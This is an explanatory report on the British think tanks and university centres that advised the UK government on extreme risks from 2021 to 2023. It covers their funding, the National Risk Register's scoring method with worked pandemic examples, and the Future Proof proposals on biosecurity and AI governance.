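# Longtermist organisations in UK resilience policy and the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

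## The organisations, their ideas and the parts of government they advised

Between 2021 and 2023, a handful of British think tanks and university research centres advised the UK government on how to prepare for catastrophes far worse than the floods and terrorist attacks that most emergency plans focus on. They worked mainly on engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and how ministers assess national risks. In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Journalists, campaigners and academics have accused a narrow network of people and donors, many of them close to the philosophy of longtermism, of setting the country's agenda on AI. How far that is true depends partly on who these organisations were, what they believed and who paid them.

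### Longtermism, effective altruism and three kinds of risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its proponents argue that people not yet born may outnumber the living many times over, that their lives matter as much as ours, and that some actions taken now, most obviously preventing human extinction, could affect all of them. Sceptics can reject any of these claims, and many reject the last because they doubt that anyone can foresee effects so far ahead.

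Effective altruism is a movement and donor community that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, compares causes on three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. On these criteria, many effective altruists prioritise malaria, lead poisoning and factory farming, so the movement is broader than longtermism, though the two share donors and institutions.

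Some researchers who study human extinction criticise their own field. Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote *Democratising Risk* from within two of its main centres, at Oxford and Cambridge. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: a technologically mature future could hold enormous value, failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and humanity has an overwhelming duty to avoid that failure, by exceptional measures if necessary. They concede that not every publication using this approach accepts all of it, but argue that the most widely read ones accept a good deal of it.

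*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the document that the advisers put to the government, uses "extreme risk" as an umbrella term for high-impact threats of global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks, which could cause significant loss of life or value across the world; the document cites research that refers to the loss of a tenth of the human population or more. It also covers existential risks, which could cause the premature extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Humanity might recover from a global catastrophe but not from an existential one. Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three lead authors, had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six in an earlier book, *The Precipice*.

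*Future Proof*'s definition of existential risk can be traced to a 2013 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, quotes almost the same definition from that paper. Bostrom wrote of "earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development, where *Future Proof* has "humanity".

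The term "extreme risk" is used loosely in practice. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and Covid-19, the example *Future Proof* relies on most, killed far fewer. Yet the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page lists the pandemic as an extreme risk event, along with AI-driven threats to democracy and major accidents in critical infrastructure. This loose usage is useful to an adviser because an official with no opinion on human extinction can still agree that the country should plan for something worse than Covid.

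### The organisations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published *Future Proof* in June 2021, is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district. It previously operated as Alpenglow, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* page. Its two founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, were civil servants. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Mercer trained as a lawyer, worked in the senior management of a London public affairs consultancy, and then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also wrote speeches for the secretary of state's office. Dannreuther worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. According to her profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, while in government she co-founded HIPE, which helps civil servants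 get the most impact from their careers. This aim is close to effective altruism's career advice.

The founders' backgrounds explain much of the Centre's method, which is to offer officials what it describes as "extra hands": costed proposals, expert briefings and comments on draft policy. The research behind *Future Proof* came largely from universities. *Future Proof* had eleven authors, of whom five worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Mercer and Dannreuther were also research affiliates. Jade Leung, who contributed to the chapter on AI, was a governance and policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI. She and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at the Oxford institute, sat on the Centre's board.

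People also moved between these bodies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's undated staff list, *Our Team*, names Nelson as head of biosecurity policy and Jess Whittlestone, formerly of the Cambridge centre, as head of AI policy. Neither Nelson nor Leung is on the board in that list, and the board's outside members come from the Tony Blair Institute and the Good Food Institute Europe.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a three-year project, but it ran until 16 April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit. By its own account, it played a part in the early growth of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI governance as fields. The institute attributes its closure to "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, where it was based: a freeze on fundraising and hiring from 2020, then a decision in late 2023 not to renew the remaining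 staff contracts. The Oxford Times quoted Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher there, as describing "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Sandberg acknowledges that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), is partial. The Decoder reports its conclusion that the institute might have needed to put more effort into university politics and relationships. None of these accounts points to a dispute over the institute's advice to government, but they all come from the institute's side.

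The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge since 2012, studies threats that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Lord Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, co-founded it. Its researchers tend to focus more on the weaknesses in society that let a hazard spread than on single hazards. In evidence to the House of Lords, Avin and colleagues argue that injustice within and between countries makes catastrophe more likely, and that rising inequality could undermine attempts to prevent it.

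The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage AI and trains people to enter the field. It began inside the Oxford institute and later became independent. Markus Anderljung, who ran its policy engagement, contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* in 2021, when GovAI was still part of the institute.

### Who paid for them

Most of the traceable money came from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and co-founded the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy mainly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures.

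The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 from Tallinn for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, then called Alpenglow, with the Centre for Effective Altruism as the receiving charity. The same round supported the other three organisations, with $145,000 from Tallinn for Cambridge's centre, $478,000 for a scheme supporting the Oxford institute, and $17,000 for GovAI from another technology entrepreneur, Jed McCaleb. Tallinn also backed the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, with $171,000. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $885,000 for Alpenglow.

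By June 2022 the Centre had received over $2.8 million through that fund and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. It had also received more than £1 million from a private foundation interested in impact investing, social responsibility and low- and middle-income countries. Open Philanthropy is not on the list. It made its large grant in August 2024, giving £4 million over three years and offering to match up to £3 million more, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*. This was three years after *Future Proof* and nine months after the summit, so the grant funded neither.

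Open Philanthropy was a much more important funder at Oxford. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* records awards of up to £13.4 million over three years, made in July 2018. A later grant of $3.1 million supported early-career researchers, which Good Ventures describes as part of work to grow the community studying "humanity's long-run future". GovAI received support in December 2021 and then, according to Good Ventures, a further $3 million for general running costs. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million.

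### Is "longtermist" a fair label?

An organisation can be called longtermist because it holds the philosophy, takes money from donors who do, or works on the risks the philosophy stresses. Critics and defenders often switch between these meanings, and which of the four organisations count as longtermist depends on the meaning used.

Judged by beliefs, the label "longtermist" fits the Future of Humanity Institute best, since the institute helped to develop longtermism and says so. The label fits the institute as a whole better than it fits some of its staff. Carla Zoe Cremer was working there when she and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, published their critique. Many people with no interest in the far future would also accept the Cambridge centre's evidence on global justice.

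The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists several inspirations on its web page: the academic study of catastrophic risk, private-sector risk management, technology governance, civil service reform, global health security, "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, and social justice. It singles out effective altruism's focus on important, neglected and tractable problems. It does not mention longtermism there, but on its own this is weak evidence that longtermism did not influence the Centre, because a think tank that wants ministers of any party to listen has good reason to play down its philosophy in public.

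*Future Proof* is a better guide, and it mostly supports the Centre's account. In the summary and introduction, Ord and colleagues base their case on the £300 billion that Covid-19 cost the country in 2020, the low cost of preparing and the danger to "our children and grandchildren", not on the vast numbers of people who might live in later centuries. A reader who cared only about people alive today could accept it. The influence of effective altruism is clearer in the choice of subjects. In line with the neglectedness test, the report leaves aside climate change and nuclear security, which it calls perhaps the best-known extreme risks, and concentrates on biosecurity and AI because policymakers give them much less attention.

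The label has more force when applied to funding. Open Philanthropy filed a small 2021 grant to the Oxford institute under "our work on longtermism", according to grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*. Taking a grant does not commit anyone to the donor's views, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its process favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that all of them like. Donors can still shape a debate by deciding which groups can afford full-time staff in Whitehall, and in 2021 few other funders were paying for policy work on catastrophic AI risk.

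Working on these risks is weak evidence that someone is a longtermist, because people who had lived through a pandemic could worry about the next one without a theory about future generations. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recommended a national centre for biosecurity in December 2020, six months before *Future Proof* was published. The government's review of defence and foreign policy in March 2021 had also already brought "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" into its plans for national resilience.

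The label "longtermist" is accurate for the Oxford institute but too strong for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, at least as a description of the Centre's beliefs. The Centre's early dependence on donors close to effective altruism is well documented. The claim that these organisations form a network is based far more on those ties of money and personnel than on anyone's moral philosophy.

### Where the advice went

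Three parts of central government are relevant to this report. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across departments. It also runs the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified and covers the most serious risks to the UK, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took charge of AI policy when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created it in February 2023. It also housed the Taskforce, the government's new team for studying the most capable AI models. No 10, the prime minister's office, is small but can make departments move faster than usual, and the Bletchley summit was Sunak's project.

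Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science before 2021, according to his biography in *Future Proof*. Advice on risk registers went to officials who revise them over years, while advice on AI in 2023 went to a new department and a prime minister who wanted to act quickly. Because these audiences differed, success with one is poor evidence of success with the other.

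The main dates, with changes of prime minister:

- March 2020: the first Covid-19 lockdown begins under Boris Johnson, prime minister since July 2019.
- March 2021: the government publishes its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy.
- June 2021: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience publishes *Future Proof*.
- September 2022: Liz Truss replaces Johnson.
- October 2022: Rishi Sunak replaces Truss.
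- December 2022: the government publishes its Resilience Framework.
- February 2023: Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- April 2023: the government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.
- August 2023: a new National Risk Register appears.
- 1–2 November 2023: the Bletchley summit takes place, and the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
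- April 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- July 2024: Keir Starmer becomes prime minister after Labour wins the general election.
- February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- July 2025: the government publishes its Resilience Action Plan.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley.

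## How the national risk register scores a risk, and why extreme risks fit it badly

Much of the advice that the think tanks and university centres gave before 2023 was about how officials assess national risks. The National Security Risk Assessment is classified, but the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) uses the same method and explains it, so readers can repeat much of the scoring. The method suits floods and train crashes but is much less useful for events that would kill hundreds of thousands of people, because its highest band for deaths starts at just over a thousand and has no upper limit.

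### From a proposed risk to a square on the matrix

Officials first ask departments, the devolved governments, scientists and outside experts which emergencies could plausibly strike the country. Each risk then gets an owner, usually a department, which estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The 2023 register covers 89 risks.

The owner writes up each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event, leaving out highly unlikely variations. This scenario can be milder than an event that has already happened. The scenario for foot and mouth disease involves culling about 1.9 million animals, although more than 6 million were culled in the 2001 outbreak. The figure is lower because the government has since tightened its controls on moving livestock.

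Next, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. For malicious acts, analysts consider the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

Impact has seven headings: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the scores into one overall figure, using a formula that the register does not give. The register does give the bands for likelihood and, as examples, for three measures of impact:

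| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

(The overlaps in the casualty column are in the original.) The register scores likelihood and impact separately, so a risk can score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood.

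Experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the figures, and officials plot each risk on a five-by-five matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. They group some of the most sensitive risks and publish only the group's average position. In 2023 the top row, labelled "catastrophic", had five entries: a pandemic, a failure of the national electricity transmission system, a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, a civil nuclear accident, and a radiation release from a nuclear site abroad.

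### A worked example: the 2023 pandemic scenario

The pandemic scenario assumes a respiratory disease that neither the government nor the public does anything effective to slow. Half the population falls ill, 4% of those people need hospital care and 2.5% of them die. For a population of 67 million:

- People who fall ill: 67,000,000 × 0.5 = 33,500,000
- People who need hospital care: 33,500,000 × 0.04 = 1,340,000
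- Deaths: 33,500,000 × 0.025 = 837,500

These results match the register's figures of about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The 2.5% applies to everyone who falls ill. If it applied only to hospital patients, the scenario would have 33,500 deaths.

Suppose the disease is four or ten times as deadly and everything else stays the same. The last column of this table extends the register's scale past 5. Each new band's upper limit is five times the previous one, as in the published bands.

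| Share of the sick who die | UK deaths | Register's score for deaths | Score if the scale continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 840,000 | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 3.35 million | 5 | 10 |
| 25% | 8.4 million | 5 | 10 |

All three pandemics get the top score. A disease that made 33.5 million people ill and killed one in 33,000 of them would get it too. On the longer scale, the death of everyone in the country would score 11, so the register's top band covers seven bands of that scale. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the same criticism in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 for deaths on a longer scale, and that the 2008 financial crisis could have scored 7 for economic cost.

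The cap affects priorities because the matrix separates risks in the top row only by likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that the milder pandemic has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the deadliest has a 2% chance. The deadliest has twice the expected death toll, at about 168,000 against 84,000. But the matrix would place it in the same row, one column to the left, so it would look like the lesser risk. The lowest likelihood band is also very wide, covering everything below one chance in 500. The matrix therefore distinguishes least well between very unlikely, very destructive events, and most extreme risks are of this kind.

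Pandemics deadlier than the one in the register's scenario do not appear on the matrix. The register mentions a few variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, but does not give a higher fatality ratio for any of them.

Even with the cap, the register shows that pandemics are dangerous. The pandemic is in the top row, further to the right than the other four entries, and its summary gives a figure of 840,000 deaths. But the matrix cannot help a minister decide how much more to spend on preparing for eight million deaths than for 840,000.

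The fatality ratio may be too low. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) traces both the 4% and the 2.5% to the government's 2011 strategy for pandemic flu. It also quotes the government's pandemic modellers, who wrote in November 2018 that a ratio above 2.5% "cannot be ruled out". The Centre suspects that the scenario is still based on flu, and the death estimates support this. Before Covid, the register's upper estimate for a flu pandemic was 750,000 deaths with half the population ill, which is what a 2.5% ratio gives for a population of 60 million. Population growth alone would produce about the same increase to 840,000.

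### The estimate of "up to 100 fatalities"

Critics of the register often quote its 2017 estimate for a new disease other than flu. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) estimated that an emerging infectious disease could give several thousand people symptoms and cause "up to 100 fatalities". The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) had already given a similar estimate, with around 2,000 people infected and "some 100 additional deaths".

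The classified figures were hardly more alarming. In an excerpt released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assessors estimated a maximum of 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties, and scored the disease 3 for deaths. They based the estimate on a fatality rate of up to 10% in the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that emerged in 2002. In a later assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they used SARS again to estimate casualties abroad. The same passage records 733 deaths among 2,102 cases of MERS, another coronavirus, a fatality rate of about 35%.

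The published register had one entry for flu pandemics and another for new diseases that would spread much less, but none for a new coronavirus that spread as easily as flu. This gap mattered more than the low estimate of deaths that Lord Arbuthnot raised in a House of Lords (2023) debate. He recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, and pointed out that some 211,000 people had since died. The estimate was for an outbreak like SARS, which health authorities around the world contained after about 8,000 cases.

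The register led officials to prepare for the wrong disease, but it did not underestimate how many people a pandemic could kill. Its upper estimate for flu deaths was more than three times the toll Arbuthnot gave for Covid. Officials planned to stockpile enough antiviral drugs to treat half the population for flu, and Hilton found no discussion of lockdowns in the health department's pandemic strategy. The government defends this approach in the 2023 register by arguing that a plan for flu should also largely work for other diseases that spread through the air.

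Civil servants told Hilton that the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence available then. Hilton disagreed, citing pre-Covid academic papers and surveys that warned that pandemics other than flu could kill millions. The 2023 register still has a separate entry for a contained outbreak of a new disease, now with up to 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of up to 25%. That would mean up to 500 deaths, which scores 4 for deaths, though the entry warns that failure to contain the outbreak could lead to a pandemic.

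### The faults critics found before 2022

Several of the criticisms were about time. In 2019 officials shortened the period that the assessment covered from five years to two, and Hilton argued that this excluded dangers that were unlikely to materialise soon but were growing, such as those from new technologies. Disinformation had been spreading for years, for example, but joined the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone infrastructure. (The government went back to five years for non-malicious risks in the 2023 edition.)

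Hilton also thought that assessors relied too much on recent events. They added volcanic ash to the register in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested such an event was highly probable. For pandemics, they looked at the Spanish flu of 1918, SARS and Ebola, and ignored the nineteenth-century cholera pandemics and earlier plagues.

In 2017 the Cabinet Office also set a minimum likelihood for non-malicious risks of 1 in 20,000 over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials considered less likely events but left them out of the final document, although Hilton says some could kill millions of people in Britain and would be fairly cheap to prepare for.

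To apply a minimum likelihood, assessors must also be able to estimate how likely a risk is. They have decades of records on floods but no comparable data on engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Hilton argued that the rule forced assessors to exclude such risks on the basis of "extremely speculative estimates", whereas good private-sector practice is to avoid relying heavily on uncertain numbers. In earlier evidence to the UK Parliament, researchers who had interviewed civil servants concluded that the neglect of new diseases "was not a one-off error" and that the process systematically ignored research on novel, future and low-probability risks.

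The most serious conceptual problem is the word "reasonable". It could mean the worst event that is reasonably likely to happen, or the worst event that it is reasonable to expect the government to prepare for. Hilton found evidence for the second meaning. For example, officials had chosen the flu scenario based on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". The assessed size of the flu risk then depends partly on how much hospitals can cope with, yet officials compare it with other risks as if it were an objective measurement. Hilton suspected that other scenarios were also too mild. The financial crisis in the 2020 register appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates.

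The Cabinet Office was also unsure about this. After the 2019 assessment, it asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The Cabinet Office's questions, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), included how officials define these scenarios, how to keep them consistent and what the alternatives are.

Critics also objected that the method measures the hazard but largely leaves out how well prepared the country is. Vulnerability affects the likelihood score for malicious acts, but has no score of its own. Avin and colleagues told the Lords that a major earthquake is a risk only where it can bring down critical infrastructure, and that an outbreak becomes a global disaster only if it spreads through transport networks and governments fail to contain it in time. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still asking officials to assess how well existing safeguards and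 crisis plans would work.

Some of these critics were closely connected. Hilton's evidence came largely from *Risk management in the UK*, a 2020 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk report written with Caroline Baylon. While working on it, Hilton also worked for Lord Rees, the centre's co-founder, on the campaign to set up the Lords committee that later heard the evidence. Ord's submission to the same committee, *Three lines of defence*, included an annex of excerpts from Hilton and Baylon's research, so the two submissions count as one critique.

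Others had reached similar conclusions separately. The 2018 journal article *The flawed promise of National Security Risk Assessment* developed criticisms that its author had already put to two parliamentary committees after the 2015 defence review. The defence think tank RUSI published *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing* soon after the 2020 edition appeared, arguing that the register should be more than "a list of bad things which can happen to us". The longtermist organisations helped to get these complaints heard in Parliament.

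### The case for the method

The register's main users are emergency planners. England has 38 local resilience forums, in which councils, the emergency services and the NHS plan together, and the other three UK nations have similar bodies. The law requires local responders to assess the risks in their area. A forum can use the pandemic scenario to work out how many hospital beds and mortuary places it might need, but it could do little with an unquantified warning about threats to civilisation. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes scenarios like the pandemic one as useful for comparing risks and preparing in proportion to them, but stresses that they are not predictions. The reviewers still wanted officials to consider a range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood.

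The government also argues that it does not need a scenario for every disaster. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or failing services, so officials can choose a representative set of scenarios and build capabilities that would help in other events too. This argument is good for moderately severe events but weaker for extreme ones, since a plan to treat 1.34 million hospital patients could fail if there were five times as many.

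In March 2022 the UK Government told the Lords committee that using "a single, consistent methodology" for both accidents and attacks was one of the assessment's strengths. Without a common method, each department could argue for its own risks in its own terms. Hilton worried that departments were already exaggerating or playing down risks to influence priorities, and doubted that a score of 5 for security meant the same as a 5 for human welfare. But Hilton also thought Britain assessed risks very well by international standards.

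The strongest argument against adding extreme risks to the matrix is that their position would depend almost entirely on whose guess officials used. In his evidence, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century, but describes this as a rough personal estimate and says other experts will disagree with it. Spread evenly over the century, this is 0.5% in five years, which would score 2 for likelihood and put AI in the top row of the matrix. An estimate a hundred times lower would be 1 in 20,000 over five years, the minimum that the Cabinet Office set in 2017. A slightly lower estimate still would remove AI from the assessment, and no record of past events could show which estimate was right.

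Hilton and the method's defenders can therefore agree that speculative probabilities are unreliable. Hilton thinks this is a poor reason to leave a risk out, while a defender can reply that an unreliable estimate doesn't justify putting a risk on the same chart as coastal flooding. The defender is right about the chart, because a dot on the matrix would make a guess look like a measurement. But that is a reason to assess extreme risks another way, which the 2023 register did not do for AI. It discussed AI briefly among the chronic risks, without a scenario or a score.

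## What Future Proof asked the government to do

*Future Proof*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published on 2 June 2021, made nineteen proposals, and repairing the risk assessment was part of only one of them. Ord and colleagues wanted ministers to act within twelve months and expected public interest in preparedness to fade after Covid-19. The timing was good because the government had promised a national resilience strategy, an AI strategy and a review of biological security, a Spending Review was coming, and Britain held the presidency of the G7.

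Future Proof welcomed the commitment in the March 2021 Integrated Review to plan for catastrophic threats, but found the review "surprisingly light on AI". The paper also found it disappointing that the review barely mentioned laboratory leaks and bioweapons and put far more emphasis on nuclear weapons.

Specialists contributed to each chapter. Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis, who jointly led the Oxford institute's biosecurity group, contributed to the biosecurity chapter, as did Piers Millett, a senior research fellow at the institute and a consultant to the World Health Organization. Jess Whittlestone of the Cambridge centre, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of GovAI contributed to the AI chapter. Sam Hilton covered risk management, and Haydn Belfield, who managed academic projects at the Cambridge centre, covered research funding.

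Seven people endorsed the report in its opening pages. Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer on Parliament's national security committee, wrote that many of the changes would cost "a rounding error in any Spending Review". The others were the former Conservative minister Oliver Letwin, the Labour peers Des Browne and Toby Harris, the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse, Lord Rees, and Andrew Weber, a former US assistant defence secretary. The ideas had reached politicians outside the longtermist world, but Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre and Browne was a visiting researcher there, so their endorsements were not independent.

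*Future Proof* used traffic-light colours to show how much attention the government already gave each area. Biosecurity got the lowest rating, amber/red, while AI and risk management got amber and research funding got green/amber. The choice of biosecurity and AI over climate change and nuclear security matches Ord's estimates of the danger. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord 2021), a working paper behind the report, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. The working paper also covers climate change, proposing a unit to plan for warming of more than six degrees, which Ord gives about a 5% chance.

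### The proposals and their cost

Ten of the nineteen proposals have a price:

| Group | Proposals with a cost | Cost per year | Proposals without a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | One body responsible for all biological threats (£1m); a leadership council and liaison officer (£1m); a prize for diagnostic software (£3m, once) | £2m | Screening of DNA orders |
| AI | Tracking AI progress (£0.6m); technical experts in government (£1.5m); stress-testing of systems (£0.2m) | £2.3m | Keeping AI out of nuclear command; a new definition of autonomous weapons |
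| Risk management | Three lines of defence (£8.3m); a red team (£0.8m); a defence software safety authority (£5m) | £14.1m | International leadership; a lower discount rate; a study of the electricity grid |
| Research | A pool of computing power (£35m) | £35m | More research on AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting |

The total is £53.4 million a year plus £3 million once, or about 80 pence a year for each person in the country.

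On biosecurity, Future Proof's first choice was the national centre that Parliament's Joint Committee had already recommended. The government had not accepted that idea, so the report suggested that the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job instead. It also proposed a prize for clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and looks for the closest matches in a database of pathogens. At about £100 a sample, doctors could use it for any illness they couldn't identify. Future Proof argues that the technique would have shown at once that Covid-19 was caused by a new relative of the SARS virus. The report also recommended that companies selling custom-made DNA check each order for dangerous pathogens.

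The red team would have been a standing group of experts who look for weaknesses by acting out disasters, such as a long internet outage or the release of a virus. Future Proof also asked Britain to propose an international treaty on risks to the future of humanity and to persuade other countries to spend a fixed share of GDP on extreme risks, as NATO members do on defence. It did not suggest a percentage, but even 0.1% of British GDP would have been more than £2 billion a year, about forty times the cost of everything in the table.

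The £53.4 million probably counts some things twice. Ord divides the £8.3 million for the three lines of defence into £4.12 million for staff and £4.14 million for a fund that the new Chief Risk Officer would spend on AI, biosecurity and defence projects. *Future Proof* also prices most of those projects separately. Without the fund, the total is about £49.3 million. Some of the figures are also very rough. The working paper puts the defence software authority at £538,000 a year, about a tenth of the figure in *Future Proof*. The computing pool makes up two-thirds of the annual total, but the working paper gives no cost for it and *Future Proof* gives £35 million without a breakdown.

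### Three lines of defence

The most ambitious proposal would have changed who in government is responsible for extreme risks. It followed a model common in finance and other industries, in which the people who run a business manage its risks, a separate risk department checks their work, and auditors check both.

Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants inside Whitehall departments would do the day-to-day work. Ord's working paper proposes eight units, with 24 staff in total, costing £2.08 million a year. The business department would have a unit for AI and the health department one for biological threats. The others would cover extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, international work and how the government manages risk. Ministers would still answer for the risks assigned to their departments.

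A Chief Risk Officer would oversee these units. The Officer's team would have eleven people, including the Officer, and cost about £1 million a year. The Officer could assign a risk to a minister, demand a plan and check whether it was good enough. The team would also assess how vulnerable the country was to each threat, something critics thought the existing method neglected.

A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, with 13 staff and a budget of £1.02 million, would make its own assessments, test departments' plans and advise the Officer. It would answer to Parliament and publish a major report alongside each Spending Review and each National Security Risk Assessment. Ord and colleagues wanted its staff to have security clearance, and wanted it to have an endowment so that ministers couldn't cut its budget. They cited Switzerland, where an independent institute gives a second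 opinion on national risks.

A severe solar storm, for example, could disable the electricity grid. The Institute might find that the country had no adequate plan for one and tell the Chief Risk Officer, who would assign the risk to the business secretary. The business secretary's grid unit would write a plan, the Officer's staff would check it, and the Institute would look for weaknesses. Parliament could ask the business secretary about any that remained.

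*Future Proof* responds to the worry that its proposal would create another isolated institution. It argues that weak accountability, more than poor coordination, is the existing system's main fault. Because no one person is responsible for risk as a whole, urgent business pushes it aside. The paper also considers a cheaper option, in which the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, would audit the government's preparations, but the office lacks expertise in extreme risks. To improve coordination, the paper also proposes an oversight committee. The Chief Risk Officer would report to both the committee's chair and a senior civil servant.

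This is a reasonable answer on accountability, but the comparison with industry has limits. A company's chief risk officer has the backing of a chief executive and a board. Ministers answer to Parliament, and an official who tells a secretary of state to rewrite a plan needs the prime minister's support to succeed. Ord recognises this and asks for a very senior appointee with "strong and vocal support" from politicians and the head of the civil service. He also wants the Officer's team to be independent of politics, which is hard to combine with his view that the office should ideally grow out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning.

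Another problem is that the Institute's head could chair the oversight committee, and would then recommend policies, supervise the official who carried them out and audit the results. Future Proof also suggests a parliamentarian as chair, which would be safer. The Institute would also need specialists in extreme risks, and in 2021 many of the obvious candidates worked at the centres that had produced the report. The proposal would therefore have given a small field a permanent place in government, though that doesn't make it self-serving, since any new public body recruits from the field it covers.

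The US news site Axios ran a favourable article on the idea, *The world needs a chief risk officer*, which treated it as the report's most important recommendation.

### What the report asked for on AI

The AI chapter divides the dangers into misuse, such as fake videos for political disruption; accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading a road; and structural risks, in which AI gradually changes society. The structural risks include mass unemployment, entrenched discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies and states. *Future Proof* devotes a paragraph to human-level AI that does not share human values. It cites a survey of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040. The report therefore covers present harms, though it classes discrimination among risks likely to appear "in the longer term".

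Future Proof asked the government to develop its own measures of what AI systems could do and how they were affecting society. Ord's working paper estimates that this would take six experts. Future Proof also called for a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technical specialists with legislators, as well as new technical posts in departments and AI training for civil servants.

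Several of Future Proof's other proposals concerned the armed forces. It asked Britain to promise never to build AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. It argued that automation would increase the risk of an accidental launch without bringing comparable benefits. A US government commission had made a similar recommendation that year. Future Proof also asked the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon then in development could do that, so the definition excluded every system that diplomats were trying to discuss.

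The £35 million pool would have given researchers free or subsidised access to the specialised computers used to train AI models, which universities could rarely afford. It was for AI safety as well as medical research, cutting carbon emissions, work on privacy and fairness, and independent checks on commercial systems, much of which a critic who cared only about present harms could support.

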